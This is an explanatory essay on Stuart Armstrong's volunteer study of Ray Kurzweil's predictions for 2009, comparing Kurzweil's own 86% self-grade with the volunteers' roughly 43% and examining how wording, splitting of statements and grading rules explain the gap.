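# Stuart Armstrong's volunteer check of Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

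## Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and the marks he gave himself

In a chapter of his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil described life in 2009. After that year ended, he graded the chapter's predictions himself and found 86% of them correct or nearly so. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had volunteers assess the same chapter in 2012 and 2013. They judged a little over 40% of the predictions true or weakly true, and in *Assessing Kurzweil* Armstrong called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment". The difference between the two results depends first on what Kurzweil wrote and how he later interpreted it.

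### The book and the law behind it

Kurzweil came to forecasting as an engineer who had built the first scanner that could read print in any typeface, a reading machine for the blind, and commercial speech recognition systems. He wrote in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010) that he had begun collecting data on how fast technology improves because most inventions fail through bad timing.

Kurzweil named the pattern he found the "law of accelerating returns". According to this law, the basic measures of information technology, above all the amount of computing a dollar buys, grow exponentially, undisturbed by wars and recessions. Any single way of building computers eventually reaches its limits. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes in the 1950s, they had a strong reason to develop something else, and the growth continued with transistors and then integrated circuits. Kurzweil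 traces this growth back to the 1890 US census. He does not use the law to predict which company will win a market, or apply it to products such as razors.

A footnote to the chapter on 2009, which the blogger Rad Geek copied out in *Claim Chowder* (2009), shows how Kurzweil estimated that year's computing power. In 1998 a $1,000 personal computer ran about 150 million instructions per second. Eleven yearly doublings, a factor of 2,048, bring that to roughly 300 billion in 2009. Kurzweil cut this to about 100 billion "calculations" per second, since an instruction does less work than a calculation. For computers built as neural networks, he started from 1 billion calculations per second for $1,000 in 1997 and reached about 4 trillion after twelve doublings. If neural computation made up a quarter of a 2009 machine's work, $1,000 would buy about a trillion calculations per second. The largest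 supercomputers were 20,000 times as powerful as a personal computer, so they would reach 20 million billion, his estimate for the human brain.

Kurzweil's much bigger forecasts rest on the same reasoning. He expects an AI that can do everything a human being can by 2029, and a "Singularity" by 2045, in which people merge with machine intelligence and multiply their own a billionfold. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil thinks the law makes the Singularity inevitable. Those forecasts couldn't be checked in 2010, but his predictions for 2009 could. They test the law only indirectly, because it concerns price and capacity, while most of the chapter concerns what people would be doing with their computers. A forecaster can be right about the first and badly wrong about the second. Rad Geek emphasized this gap, arguing that plenty of people booked their travel online by 2009,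 but nobody did it by chatting with an animated sales agent, because nobody wanted to.

The chapter is thirteen pages long and has ten headings, from "The Computer Itself" to "Philosophy". Kurzweil wrote it as continuous prose in the present tense ("It is now 2009"), without numbered claims or probabilities, and often used words like "commonly", "routinely" and "typically". The chapter ends with a dialogue in which he asks Molly, a character living in 2009, how his predictions have turned out. She answers "Not very well" and says the translating telephones keep making mistakes, though she uses one to talk to her fiancé's father in Belgium.

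### Two counts of one chapter

Readers began judging the predictions before 2009 ended. *Disappointment in the Future* (2008) repeated a list of them compiled by a member of the ImmInst forum, and the verdict was gloomy. Newsweek printed a sidebar listing three successes and more failures. In a letter that the Foresight Institute quoted in *Kurzweil responds to Newsweek*, Kurzweil protested that some of the "false" predictions were true and the others were only a few years away.

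In January 2010 Michael Anissimov, who wrote the blog Accelerating Future and seems to have admired Kurzweil, listed seven predictions that looked wrong. John Rennie, a former editor in chief of Scientific American, recounted the exchange in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010). Kurzweil replied that it was unfair to single out seven predictions when the book contained 108, and he supplied a tally of all of them. His objection was reasonable, because seven hand-picked failures give no idea of the failure rate. He also promised an analysis of every prediction. That document is dated October 2010, though it cites stock prices from that December, and its total differs from the one in his earlier tally.

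| Kurzweil's verdict | Reply to Anissimov, January 2010 | Report dated October 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 89 | 115 |
| Essentially correct | 13 | 12 |
| Partially correct | 3 | 17 |
| About ten years off | 2 | counted as wrong |
| Wrong | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 108 | 147 |

The top two rows add up to 102 of 108 predictions (94%) in the first count and 127 of 147 (86%) in the second. The 86% figure became more widely cited. Luu notes in *Futurist predictions* that others have repeated it, including Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil.

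Kurzweil divided the same book differently for the two counts, and the predictions in the longer list vary greatly in length. Six words about a personal computer, "which also serves as her phone", count as one prediction, which he marked correct. He split a single sentence about government access to files and the popularity of encryption into two predictions and marked both correct. But he counted five sentences on intelligent assistants, including a poll about which personalities users prefer, as one prediction, which he marked "partially correct". The percentage can therefore change by several points depending on how the text is divided.

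### The case for "essentially correct"

Kurzweil used the label "essentially correct" for predictions that had not come true by the end of 2009 but probably would within a year or two. He counted them as successes partly because he had made the book's predictions by decade (2009, 2019, 2029, then 2099) and thought it wrong to hold them to a particular year. He also wrote that his critics had said he would be off by decades or centuries, or that the predictions would never come true, rather than that he would be off by a few years.

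Kurzweil illustrates this with the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 2002 he bet the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass by 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to a charity the winner chooses. The Long Now Foundation, which wrote about the predictions in *Is Kurzweil’s Future Arriving?*, hosts the bet. In a film Kurzweil made, an AI named Ramona fails the test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. Kurzweil conceded that Kapor would then win the bet, but argued that his own picture of the future would still be "essentially correct", because Kapor's objection was never that the machine would need four more years.

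The supercomputer forecast shows why this seemed natural to him. One critic had called the figure of 20 million billion calculations per second "wildly, laughably wrong". Kurzweil pointed to Sequoia, a machine with exactly that speed that IBM was building and expected to start in 2012. By his own account, it would be nearly eight times as fast as the fastest computer at the time. If speeds double every year, an eightfold shortfall is only a three-year delay.

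Kurzweil's argument is fair for a reader who wants to know whether machines will ever match people, because a slip of four years hardly matters. It is much weaker as a way to mark dated forecasts. A missed date is still missed even if critics expected the advance to take centuries, and Kurzweil said he made forecasts to get the timing right. Rennie pressed this point, arguing that a business that had staked its products on widespread real-time speech translation in the decade after the book would have been in trouble.

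Still, the disputed label "essentially correct" has a limited effect on Kurzweil's score, which drops from 86% to 78% if the twelve predictions he gave that label are not counted as correct. Most of the high score comes from the 115 predictions he called entirely correct, so it depends largely on how he interpreted their wording.

### How Kurzweil read his own wording

Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry such as wristwatches, rings, earrings" and other ornaments, and he marked the prediction correct. He argued that in the 1990s people carried heavy portable computers under an arm, and now they kept them in shirt pockets or hung them from belt loops. Runners wore iPods on their sleeves, hearing aids contained computers, and one clothing company sold a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He also cited a market researcher's figure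 of about 500 million processors going into wearable products in 2009. He added that "personal computer" should not mean only what shops sell under that name, and that "commonly" does not mean always. Both remarks are reasonable, but a phone in a pocket is not embedded in the jacket, and he gave little evidence about rings and earrings, which the prediction names.

Kurzweil also predicted that people would typically have "at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies", joined in a "body LAN", a small local network. He marked this essentially correct. As evidence, he described an imagined person at a desk, with a phone, a camera, an iPod or a wireless headset in various pockets and a computer and a printer within reach. He argued that many such devices hold more than one processor, which brings the total "close to a dozen", and that chips with several cores would soon push it higher.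 His count therefore depends on treating each core as a computer and the desk as part of the space around the body. On the network, he mentioned only Bluetooth and Wi-Fi. Rennie asked how many of these gadgets, beyond a phone and its earpiece, were in any sense networked together.

The third example is the translating telephone, which lets an English speaker and a Japanese speaker each hear the other in their own language. In the chapter, it is "commonly used for many language pairs" and is a routine function of a personal computer. Kurzweil again rated his prediction "essentially correct". He cited two-way English-Arabic software that IBM had delivered to the US military in 2006, his own prototype from 2008, and Jibbigo, a Spanish-English iPhone app released in October 2009. Jibbigo later became the top iPhone app in Japan within days of its launch there. Kurzweil wrote that he had predicted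 common use, not ubiquity, but acknowledged that one could argue about how common it was.

An app less than three months old at the deadline is weak evidence of common use. A bigger problem is that Kurzweil gave the same technology a different grade elsewhere in the document, on much the same evidence. Under "Disabilities", the chapter describes listening machines that translate speech in real time, "so they are commonly used by hearing people as well". Kurzweil said this meant a translating telephone, cited Jibbigo, and marked the prediction simply correct.

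### Rennie, Knapp and the trouble with hindsight

Rennie's article, from the end of 2010, complained that the predictions had so many loopholes that they were almost impossible to prove false, and that the clearest successes were not very original. His first example of a loophole came from a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil announced that computers would "disappear" by 2010. If that meant only that phones and other small devices would take over much of what computers did, Rennie argued, it had largely happened already, since people could buy a BlackBerry or a Treo smartphone in 2002. A reading that loose makes the prediction correct, but no longer a prediction about the future. The same problem affects the prediction about computers in clothing. Kurzweil defends it by pointing out how bulky portable machines were when he wrote, but handheld organisers and the first smartphones had appeared in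 the mid-1990s.

Kurzweil had predicted that three-dimensional chips, which stack circuits in layers, would be in common use, and he told Anissimov that "many if not most" semiconductors were already of this kind. Rennie called them a niche product and cited a market survey projecting that even by 2015 they would have about a quarter of the memory market and 6% of the rest. In his long report, Kurzweil made a narrower claim about chips for camera sensors and tiny mechanical devices, and quoted a forecast that one leading type would have 6% of the whole market by 2015. He still insisted that the prediction was not false.

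Kurzweil had been praised for predicting in a 1990 book that people would live online. Rennie questioned how original this was, since France had been handing out free terminals for its Minitel network since 1981, and by 1987 the French were using almost three million of them to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers.

Kurzweil's direct reply to Rennie opened with the word "foolproof" and put much emphasis on it, but an editor at IEEE Spectrum had inserted that word after Rennie last saw the text. The magazine apologised. Kurzweil's broader answer repeated what he had already told Anissimov, that reviewers must avoid selection bias and "myopic interpretations" of his words. Rennie found that hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's defences, which relied on the exact wording whenever it helped him.

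Alex Knapp went through the predictions again for Forbes in March 2012 and found most of them wrong. Kurzweil had predicted continued economic expansion driven by computing. Knapp answered that the technology bubble had burst, a decade of stagnation had followed, and better computing had arguably made possible the financial products behind the crash. "Wrong in every way," he concluded. Kurzweil had already marked the chapter's version of this claim correct. That version begins "Despite occasional corrections" and predicts "continuous economic expansion". In its defence, he pointed out that US output, adjusted for inflation, grew 21% from 1999 to 2009 and fell in only one of those years. The two men disagree mainly about whether a financial crisis counts as an occasional correction, and nothing in the chapter settles that.

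Kurzweil sent Knapp a rebuttal, which Knapp posted on his blog. The New Atlantis thought it made a few good points, but noted that Kurzweil cited a detailed report confirming his accuracy without mentioning that he had written it himself. Kurzweil maintained that his predictions were "unarguably accurate", as Robertson reported in *Ray Kurzweil’s predictions for 2009 were ‘unarguably accurate,’ he says*, and complained that people easily forget what the late 1990s were like.

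Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a past event as more predictable than it was before it happened. The chapter's opening claim, that people mainly use portable computers, now looks too obvious to deserve credit, yet worldwide laptop sales did not overtake desktop sales until the third quarter of 2008, and then only by 38.6 million to 38.5 million. Rennie's case about Minitel avoids this bias because he relied on what newspapers printed in 1987. Most judgements that a prediction was obvious have no such evidence behind them. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long journeys while local roads stayed "predominantly conventional". One person who graded the chapter wrote in *What are the most interesting and useful conclusions we can reasonably draw* that some of the predictions seemed almost trivial, but then wondered whether the remark about local roads would still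 have seemed trivial if the intelligent roads had been built.

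## The ten-paragraph trial and the design of the volunteer test

Armstrong's interest in the chapter came from a worry about experts in general. People learn to judge well when they get quick feedback, but someone who forecasts human-level AI may wait decades to find out whether they were right. Armstrong held that formal models do better than experts, but that an expert still has to choose the model for unprecedented events. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) used Kurzweil's book as one of five case studies and concluded that experts are generally overconfident. The part on Kurzweil, which Armstrong also posted as *AI prediction case study 4*, classed Kurzweil's forecasts as a mixture of expert judgement, models and indirect philosophical argument. Armstrong thought Kurzweil's past predictions were much better evidence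 of how far to trust his judgement than a comparison of his credentials with those of his critics.

Some of the case against AI experts later turned out to rest on an error. In 2012 Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared forecasts of when AI would arrive and concluded that experts' forecasts looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that finding to a mistake in building and reading a spreadsheet, and both authors agreed with her. Neither the argument about missing feedback nor the case for checking old predictions depends on that comparison.

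### Ten paragraphs drawn at random

Armstrong counted 63 prediction paragraphs in the chapter on 2009. In 2012 he picked ten of them at random and marked each one as true, weakly true, weakly false or false. Because the choice was random, Kurzweil could not repeat his complaint to Anissimov about hand-picked failures.

Armstrong judged the predictions as written, reasoning that a prediction in a book is a form of communication, so if Kurzweil meant something else, the fault was Kurzweil's. He gave no credit for near misses. He also ignored how hard or original a prediction was, partly because of hindsight bias and partly because knowing that others had the same idea means little without evidence of how widely it was believed. His one concession was to count a prediction as true if it held at any point up to the end of 2011, because he felt that Kurzweil had forced many of them into a "ten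 years from 1999" format.

A commenter called satt marked the same ten paragraphs before looking at anyone else's verdicts. The table compares both sets of marks with those in Kurzweil's 2010 report, which splits some of the paragraphs into several predictions.

| Paragraph | Armstrong | satt | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Cables are disappearing | Weakly true | False | Correct |
| 7. Most text comes from dictation software | False | False | Partially correct |
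| 8. Spoken-language interfaces are ubiquitous | Weakly true | False | Partially correct |
| 18. Computers are central to education | True | Weakly true | Correct (two predictions) |
| 20. Students have light tablets and mostly talk to them | Weakly false | False | Essentially correct, partially correct, wrong, correct |
| 26. Palm-sized machines read print to the blind | True | False, with a question mark | Correct (two predictions) |
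| 29. Walking machines help paraplegics | True, but late | True enough | Correct |
| 44. Intelligent roads are in use | False | False | Wrong, about ten years off |
| 48. The underclass is stable and politically neutralised | Weakly true and weakly false | False | Correct (two predictions) |
| 53. Virtual experience software is popular | Weakly false | False | Correct (three predictions) |

Armstrong judged five paragraphs true to some extent and four false to some extent, and he could not classify one. He then read through the rest of the chapter informally and thought the proportions were about right.

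People judged the cables paragraph differently on much the same evidence. Armstrong's own office was full of cables, but wireless equipment had clearly spread, so he rated the paragraph weakly true. The reader satt thought that wired mice, printers and displays were still more common than wireless ones, and that there were surely more wired components in the world than in 1999. Kurzweil answered that he had written that cables "are disappearing", not that they have gone. Another reader checked the five kinds of device named in the paragraph and found microphones mostly wireless, displays wired, and the other three mostly wired. This reader accused Armstrong of forgetting that every added detail is another thing a forecaster has to get right.

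Under the same rule, that every part of a paragraph had to be more or less true, satt put Kurzweil's score at 10 to 20%, but conceded that marking sentence by sentence would raise it. A third reader, who also marked the ten paragraphs before seeing Armstrong's verdicts, gave Kurzweil four and thought even that was generous. Armstrong replied that he had thought he was erring in the opposite direction, which he took as another sign of how subjective the assessment was.

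In his own assessment, Kurzweil marked the dictation paragraph "partially correct", although he admitted that speech recognition did not produce the majority of text. He marked nearly the same claim wrong in the students' paragraph, where it is a separate sentence. Armstrong read these marks only after finishing his own and found that Kurzweil had resolved nearly every ambiguous clause in his own favour. Armstrong could not tell whether Kurzweil was twisting the predictions, was suffering from hindsight bias, or had meant something different from what he wrote.

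For example, Kurzweil measured the underclass by the US poverty rate, which averaged 13.75% in the 1990s and 12.52% in the following decade, and called that rate stable. Armstrong noted that the underclass had grown if measured by inequality and shrunk if measured by schooling. He refused to compromise between the two results, because a more detailed claim made in 1999 would probably have been false.

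### The probability calculation

Armstrong then asked what ten verdicts imply about the whole chapter. Suppose that every prediction has the same chance *p* of coming true, independently of the others. Before looking at the verdicts, he treated all values of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. Each true verdict multiplies the weight of a given *p* by *p*, and each false verdict multiplies it by 1 − *p*. He counted the underclass paragraph as true or false with equal probability, so the weights after all ten verdicts (the "posterior") are proportional to

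(1 − *p*)⁵*p*⁵ + (1 − *p*)⁴*p*⁶

Both terms contain (1 − *p*)⁴*p*⁵. Factoring that out leaves (1 − *p*) + *p*, which is 1, so the undecided paragraph drops out and only five successes and four failures remain. The mean of such a distribution is the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of verdicts plus two, which gives 6/11, or about 54.5%.

Armstrong called this excellent for a decade that included the September 11 attacks and the Great Recession, since a prediction can usually fail in far more ways than it can succeed. He admitted that he had no records of other futurists to compare it with. A reader later proposed a comparison with Joseph McMoneagle, a "remote viewer" who claims to see the future by psychic means. McMoneagle made precise predictions in his 1998 book, such as that the average computer in 2008 would have 128 megabytes of memory.

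Kurzweil's self-assessment was much less consistent with Armstrong's marks. His lower figure of 86% falls at about the 99th percentile of the distribution, so on those marks the true rate has less than a 1% chance of being higher. When Armstrong counted the paragraph on virtual experiences as true, 86% moved to the 96th percentile, and when he also counted the one on the underclass as true, it moved to the 94th. Changing a third verdict moved it to the 81st, which is no longer very remarkable, but that meant changing three of the ten marks.

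The predictions are not really independent. Dictation, language interfaces and the students' tablets all depend on speech recognition, so they tend to fail together, and ten such verdicts provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones would. Even if we treat the predictions as independent, the distribution is wide, with its middle 95% running from about 26% to 81%.

The ten paragraphs drawn were also somewhat unfavorable to Kurzweil. In his report, he divides them into 18 predictions and marks 13 (72%) correct or essentially correct. They include two of the three predictions in the chapter that he called wrong. Some of the gap between 54% and 86% is therefore probably due to bad luck in the draw.

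The bigger problem is that the calculation takes one grader's standard as given. Using satt's two successes and eight failures in the same formula lowers the mean to 25%, a much larger change than flipping the two doubtful verdicts produces.

Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was most likely good at predicting, but also overconfident, reluctant to admit misses and so unlikely to learn from them. Forecasters are overconfident if, for example, well under 80% of the things they gave an 80% chance happen. Kurzweil attached no probabilities to his predictions, so nobody can say how sure he was of them in 1999. The trial showed that he graded his own predictions generously in 2010. That is a different failing, but it matters to anyone who relies on him to notice when his newer forecasts go wrong.

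### 172 statements and nine assessors

When Armstrong asked for help later in 2012, he wrote that nobody should trust one person's opinion of a small sample. He had split the chapter into 172 short statements. He looked for volunteers on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning and AI, and on Reddit's futurology board, and asked each volunteer how many statements they would take. He told them to do some research on each statement, keep their verdicts to themselves and avoid reading his trial first. He accepted one volunteer who had already read it, on condition that this person tried to ignore it.

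*Assessing Kurzweil* reports that 18 people volunteered and nine delivered assessments. That is a reasonable rate for unpaid work, since the charity evaluator GiveWell had apparently lost about 80% of its volunteers. But the nine who finished may well have had stronger feelings about Kurzweil, for or against, than the nine who dropped out. They made 531 assessments of the 172 statements, an average of about three per statement. The least active assessor judged ten statements and the most active judged all of them.

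Every assessor received the numbers from 1 to 172 in a separate random order and worked down the list, so even someone who stopped after ten statements had marked a random sample of the chapter. Readers had also asked for several people to mark the same statements, to show how often they agreed. One reader advised varying the pairs, so that the agreement rate would not just reflect the habits of two particular people. The separate random orders made different pairs of assessors overlap by chance. The assessors departed from their lists only three times, apparently by accident, and Armstrong kept those answers.

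The scale had five ratings: true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false and false. "Cannot decide" was new, and assessors could use it for cases like the underclass paragraph.

A second set of volunteers, on the site Youtopia, worked in parallel. They could choose which statements to assess, and anyone who disagreed with a verdict could add a second opinion in another column but not overwrite the first. They produced 171 first verdicts, covering all but one of the statements, and 33 second opinions. Because they chose their own statements and could see an earlier verdict before adding their own, this group is a weaker check than the nine assessors.

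### The seven instructions

Armstrong sent the assessors seven instructions, most of which tend to raise or lower the score. The first set the place as the United States, unless a statement said otherwise, and extended the deadline to the end of 2011. That helps Kurzweil, and it overlaps heavily with his own label "essentially correct". A reader who criticized the trial thought this was too lenient, arguing that if everybody expects a technology to arrive eventually, good timing is the only impressive part of a ten-year forecast. Armstrong replied that he had been flexible on purpose. His trial verdict on walking machines shows the effect of this rule, since he counted the paragraph as true despite finding the 2009 date wrong.

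Instruction six also helps Kurzweil, because it forbids marking predictions down for being trivial. "Computers will get faster" counts as a true prediction. The assessors had to judge accuracy alone, as Armstrong had done in his trial.

Instruction two is the most unusual: "A prediction is something that allows you to make a profit." Armstrong asked the assessors to consider whether a person who believed the statement in 1999 could have done better in life than someone who did not. A correct prediction earned no credit if nobody at the time could have understood it, which lowers the score for cryptic or loosely worded statements. This is hard to reconcile with instruction six, because knowing that computers will get faster would not make anyone rich. The two instructions are consistent only if "profit" tests whether a statement made enough sense beforehand to be usable. An assessor who took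 the word literally would have marked obvious truths too harshly.

Instruction four has a similar effect because it denies Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt. Armstrong's example was "Two mighty towers will fall". After September 2001 it seems to describe the attacks on New York, but it would fit the decline of two institutions just as well, or a film of Tolkien's *The Two Towers*. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* pointed out that a forecaster who has the right idea but expresses it badly loses marks under this rule, because readers misunderstand unclear writing at random and most random predictions are false. Armstrong accepted this because somebody making plans in 1999 had only the words on the page to go by.

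The third instruction was for assessors to decide for themselves what "many", "most" and "routinely" mean, by asking how they would have pictured such a future in 1999. Armstrong thought this might be the most important part of the job. The instruction doesn't bias the ratings in either direction, but it lets assessors' judgments diverge. Another comment on *Assessing Kurzweil* noted that even a sentence of the form "X is Y" can mean always, usually or at least once, and Kurzweil wrote most of his chapter in such sentences.

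Under instruction five, assessors could use neighbouring statements as context but had to mark only the one in front of them. Suppose a forecaster predicts a terrorist attack in one sentence and an exact number of deaths in the next. If the attack happens but the number is wrong, only the second statement is false. This raises the score compared with satt's rule, because one wrong detail no longer makes a whole paragraph false. Under instruction seven, assessors had to follow their random lists. This favours neither side, but it stops people from choosing the predictions they already had opinions about. The Youtopia group received neither instruction.

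### Blinding and reversed statements

All the assessors knew whose predictions they were marking. A reader of the trial had already urged Armstrong to use independent raters who did not know, such as undergraduates or workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The reader also proposed a control in which some raters would see the statement that a technology will be ubiquitous and others would see the statement that it will not be. If the raters were consistent, the percentages agreeing with each statement should add up to no more than 100%. The reader suspected the total would be higher, because experiments with horoscopes and psychic readings had shown a similar effect.

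Armstrong called this a good idea and said he would do it. But when he recruited volunteers, he announced that the test would be unblinded, because he doubted that he could find many people who knew about technology and had not heard of Kurzweil's predictions. Several readers disagreed. One, whose friends were mostly graduate students and geeks, had never heard any of them mention Kurzweil. Others suggested asking people what they knew and quietly discarding those who knew too much. Armstrong said he would look into Mechanical Turk, but added that volunteers who searched the web for evidence would soon discover the author anyway, and that a semi-famous name attracted more volunteers. His point about searching is a good one, because blind raters would have had to work from memory, which is a poor substitute for looking up a claim about orthotic devices or military drones.

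The volunteers could still be prejudiced. One person who signed up for about ten statements said beforehand that Kurzweil's later book *The Singularity Is Near* was "utterly, comprehensively wrongheaded", and expected relatively few of the predictions to have come true. Another reader, who had already re-marked the ten trial paragraphs, stayed out partly for fear of being biased. But a futurology board is also likely to attract Kurzweil's admirers, so it is hard to say which way the recruiting biased the marks.

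Armstrong took all 172 statements from the book and didn't reword any to say the opposite. If people tend to agree with whatever they read, the assessors marked Kurzweil too generously, so this flaw can't explain why their marks were so far below the ones he gave himself. Hostility towards him could explain part of that gap, and only raters who didn't know the predictions were his could have ruled it out.

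## What the volunteers found and why the marks differ

Armstrong published the marks in January 2013. The nine assessors gave 531 verdicts, of which 172 (32%) were a plain "false". Kurzweil had marked only 2% of his own predictions wrong.

| Verdict | Assessments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
| Cannot decide | 58 | 11% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
| False | 172 | 32% |

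The score of 42% in *Assessing Kurzweil* is the sum of two rounded shares, 27% and 15%. The exact counts, which Armstrong and colleagues gave in 2014, add up to 228 of 531, or 43%. Excluding the undecided verdicts raises the score to 228 of 473, or 48%, while counting only "true" verdicts lowers it to 27%. Each of these is a defensible summary, and none comes near 86%. Counting every "cannot decide" and "weakly false" verdict in Kurzweil's favor would still give him only 359 of 531, or 68%, so the gap doesn't depend on how we treat the middle of the scale.

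One assessor, Olivia Schaefer, marked all 172 statements and so supplied about a third of the data. If she was unusually strict or lenient, she could have shifted the total a long way. Armstrong therefore also calculated percentages for each of the nine assessors and averaged them, which gave someone with ten verdicts as much weight as Schaefer. This changed the figures by about one percentage point. Because Schaefer marked every statement in the chapter, bad luck in the draw mattered much less here than in the ten-paragraph trial, where it had probably hurt Kurzweil.

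### The Youtopia group

The Youtopia volunteers marked more harshly. Malo Bourgon set up this parallel test on Youtopia, a site where volunteers earned points, and about five people made 204 assessments. Of these, 30% were true or weakly true and 57% were false or weakly false, including 41% plainly false. Armstrong and colleagues gave this result less weight because the test was neither blinded nor randomised. The difference in blinding can only be that the Youtopia volunteers could see each other's verdicts, since the nine assessors also knew whose predictions they were marking.

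The group could choose which statements to mark, but their first verdicts covered 171 of the 172, so nobody could lower the score much by picking out Kurzweil's failures. They worked without the instruction to mark each statement separately from its neighbours, so some of them may have marked a true statement down because the one before it was false. With only about five people in the group, one or two strict markers would also be enough to produce a difference of twelve points.

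It is less clear how well the volunteers agreed with one another. A reader, satt, looked through the raw marks and thought that the Youtopia volunteers agreed fairly well on the 33 statements with a second opinion, while the nine assessors seemed to disagree more. In the comments on *Assessing Kurzweil*, satt called this only a first impression and suspected that disagreement is easier to notice when a statement has three or more marks. The second opinions were also not independent of the first. A proper agreement rate would have helped to explain why the volunteers' marks differed from Kurzweil's. If his wording was the main problem, the assessors should often have disagreed with one another. If they mostly agreed with one another but not with him, the problem more likely lies in his marking or in some prejudice they shared.

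### Why Kurzweil's marks were so much higher

The deadline can't explain why the marks differ. The grace period gave Kurzweil until the end of 2011, which could only have raised the assessors' marks. It covered some of the predictions he had called essentially correct. For example, he conceded that most purchases of books, music, films and games still involved a physical object in 2009, but thought that this had largely changed in 2010. The Sequoia supercomputer, due in 2012, missed even the extended deadline. But all twelve predictions he called essentially correct contribute only 8 points to his 86%, too few to account for the 43-point gap.

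Vague words probably explain more of the difference. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* would call a thing "common" if it isn't surprising to see it, and "typical" if it would be surprising not to. This reader thought Kurzweil called things typical when they were merely unsurprising, and common as soon as they were on sale. Kurzweil may not have been even that consistent. When he discussed his prediction that people would "typically" have a dozen computers around them, he wrote that this was arguably typical already but would become "very common" within a couple of years, as if "common" were the stronger word.

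Some predictions also used nouns that could be read in more than one way. Kurzweil predicted that most portable computers would not have keyboards, and he marked this correct by counting music players, cameras, phones and game consoles as portable computers. One assessor listed it among Kurzweil's impressive successes. Another reader objected that notebooks still had keyboards and outsold tablets, and that people did not typically use a smartphone in place of a notebook.

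Even a prediction with a number in it could be open to interpretation. The chapter says that at least half of all transactions take place online. Kurzweil marked this correct, mainly because of financial markets, where computers trade shares automatically and currency trading alone came to more than $3 trillion a day. "Transactions" can be read that way, but the assessors had to consider what a reader in 1999 would have imagined, and many readers would have thought of shopping.

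Kurzweil attributed the criticism to ignorance of what was already on the market. In November 2009, he wrote, some observers thought that dictating freely to a mobile phone was still far off, and a month later a dictation program was the most popular free iPhone app. He had a point, since satt almost marked the prediction about walking machines false before learning from a link in Armstrong's post that such machines existed. But this explanation fits the critics of 2010 better than it fits the assessors, who were marking about three years after the original deadline, when a product that was new in December 2009 was no longer obscure.

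One reader proposed showing the assessors Kurzweil's arguments and counting how many marks changed. That would have been a good test, because it is easier to correct a missing fact than to change how someone reads "common". Another reader wanted to compare the assessors' reasons with Kurzweil's for each prediction. Armstrong replied that only about a quarter of the assessments came with comments, some of them very informal, and that he thought the assessors who wrote them would be uncomfortable having them published.

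The evidence is better for the opposite error, that Kurzweil overestimated how far new technology had spread. Rennie had already found him doing this with three-dimensional chips, in IEEE Spectrum. Kurzweil also marked as correct his prediction that virtual environments "with full visual realism" would have replaced the chat rooms of the 1990s. He cited Skype, the two thousand or so virtual meeting rooms that Cisco had sold, and a system called Teleportec, through which he gave about twenty speeches a year as an apparently three-dimensional image. He added that no other speaker in the world had one in a personal office. Two thousand meeting rooms and his own office are poor evidence that virtual environments had replaced chat rooms, and someone with such an office may well misjudge what is normal elsewhere.

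Kurzweil also graded his numerical predictions generously. He had predicted that the average household would have more than a hundred computers, most of them in appliances and built-in communication systems. He called this essentially correct after quoting an estimate of about 30 per home and adding three dozen for a car, which makes about 66. A second car would bring the total to about a hundred, but the prediction didn't mention cars.

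### Splitting the text

The way Kurzweil counted his predictions also helped him. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* imagined four statements, with the last three depending on the first. A forecaster would naturally count four successes if they all came true, but may count the whole block as a single failure if the first one fails.

Kurzweil's score depends partly on how he divided his text into predictions. He split a description of how people buy and rent books, music and films online into five predictions, and marked four correct and one essentially correct. He counted three sentences on intelligent roads as one prediction, which he marked wrong. In the ten paragraphs in Armstrong's trial, Kurzweil counted 18 predictions and gave himself 13 successes, or 72%, but he marked only six of the ten paragraphs, or 60%, correct throughout. Counting predictions instead of paragraphs therefore raised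 his score by up to 12 points in that small sample, whether or not he intended it.

Splitting passages into separate statements could also help Kurzweil's score with the assessors. The passage on roads begins "Intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel" and ends "Local roads, though, are still predominantly conventional". In the trial it was one paragraph, which Armstrong marked false, so Kurzweil scored zero out of one. In the list of 172, these two sentences are separate statements. One assessor marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil scored one out of two for the same words.

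Readers disagreed about whether the split was fair. One defended it, arguing that "A, though B" makes two independent claims. In "A, because B", A depends on B, so it is arguably unfair to count two failures if both are false. Another reader replied that the remark about local roads adds almost nothing, since saying that intelligent roads are mainly for long journeys already implies that local roads are ordinary. A third suggestion was to treat the two sentences as one ambitious prediction, worth two points, and give partial credit.

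The second reader seems to have the better argument. Another reason to distrust the split is that Kurzweil was almost certain to get at least one of the two statements right. If nobody builds intelligent roads, local roads stay conventional, so the statement about local roads can only fail if the technology spreads further than he expected. The chapter has other cautious statements, such as the one that household robots are "not yet fully accepted". Counting such statements separately raises the assessors' score, so it can't explain why their total was so much lower than Kurzweil's.

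### Was 30% better than chance?

Armstrong argued in *Assessing Kurzweil* that even the Youtopia group's 30% was much higher than chance, because the predictions were not yes-or-no questions. Coin tosses would get about half of a list of yes-or-no questions right, but there is no such figure for a statement like "Memory is completely electronic". When a reader asked how he had calculated the chance rate, Armstrong answered that it was a subjective impression. He said the predictions were too varied and ambiguous for a proper base rate, but a few that he picked at random looked quite specific, such as the prediction that computer security would be the main focus of the US Department of Defense.

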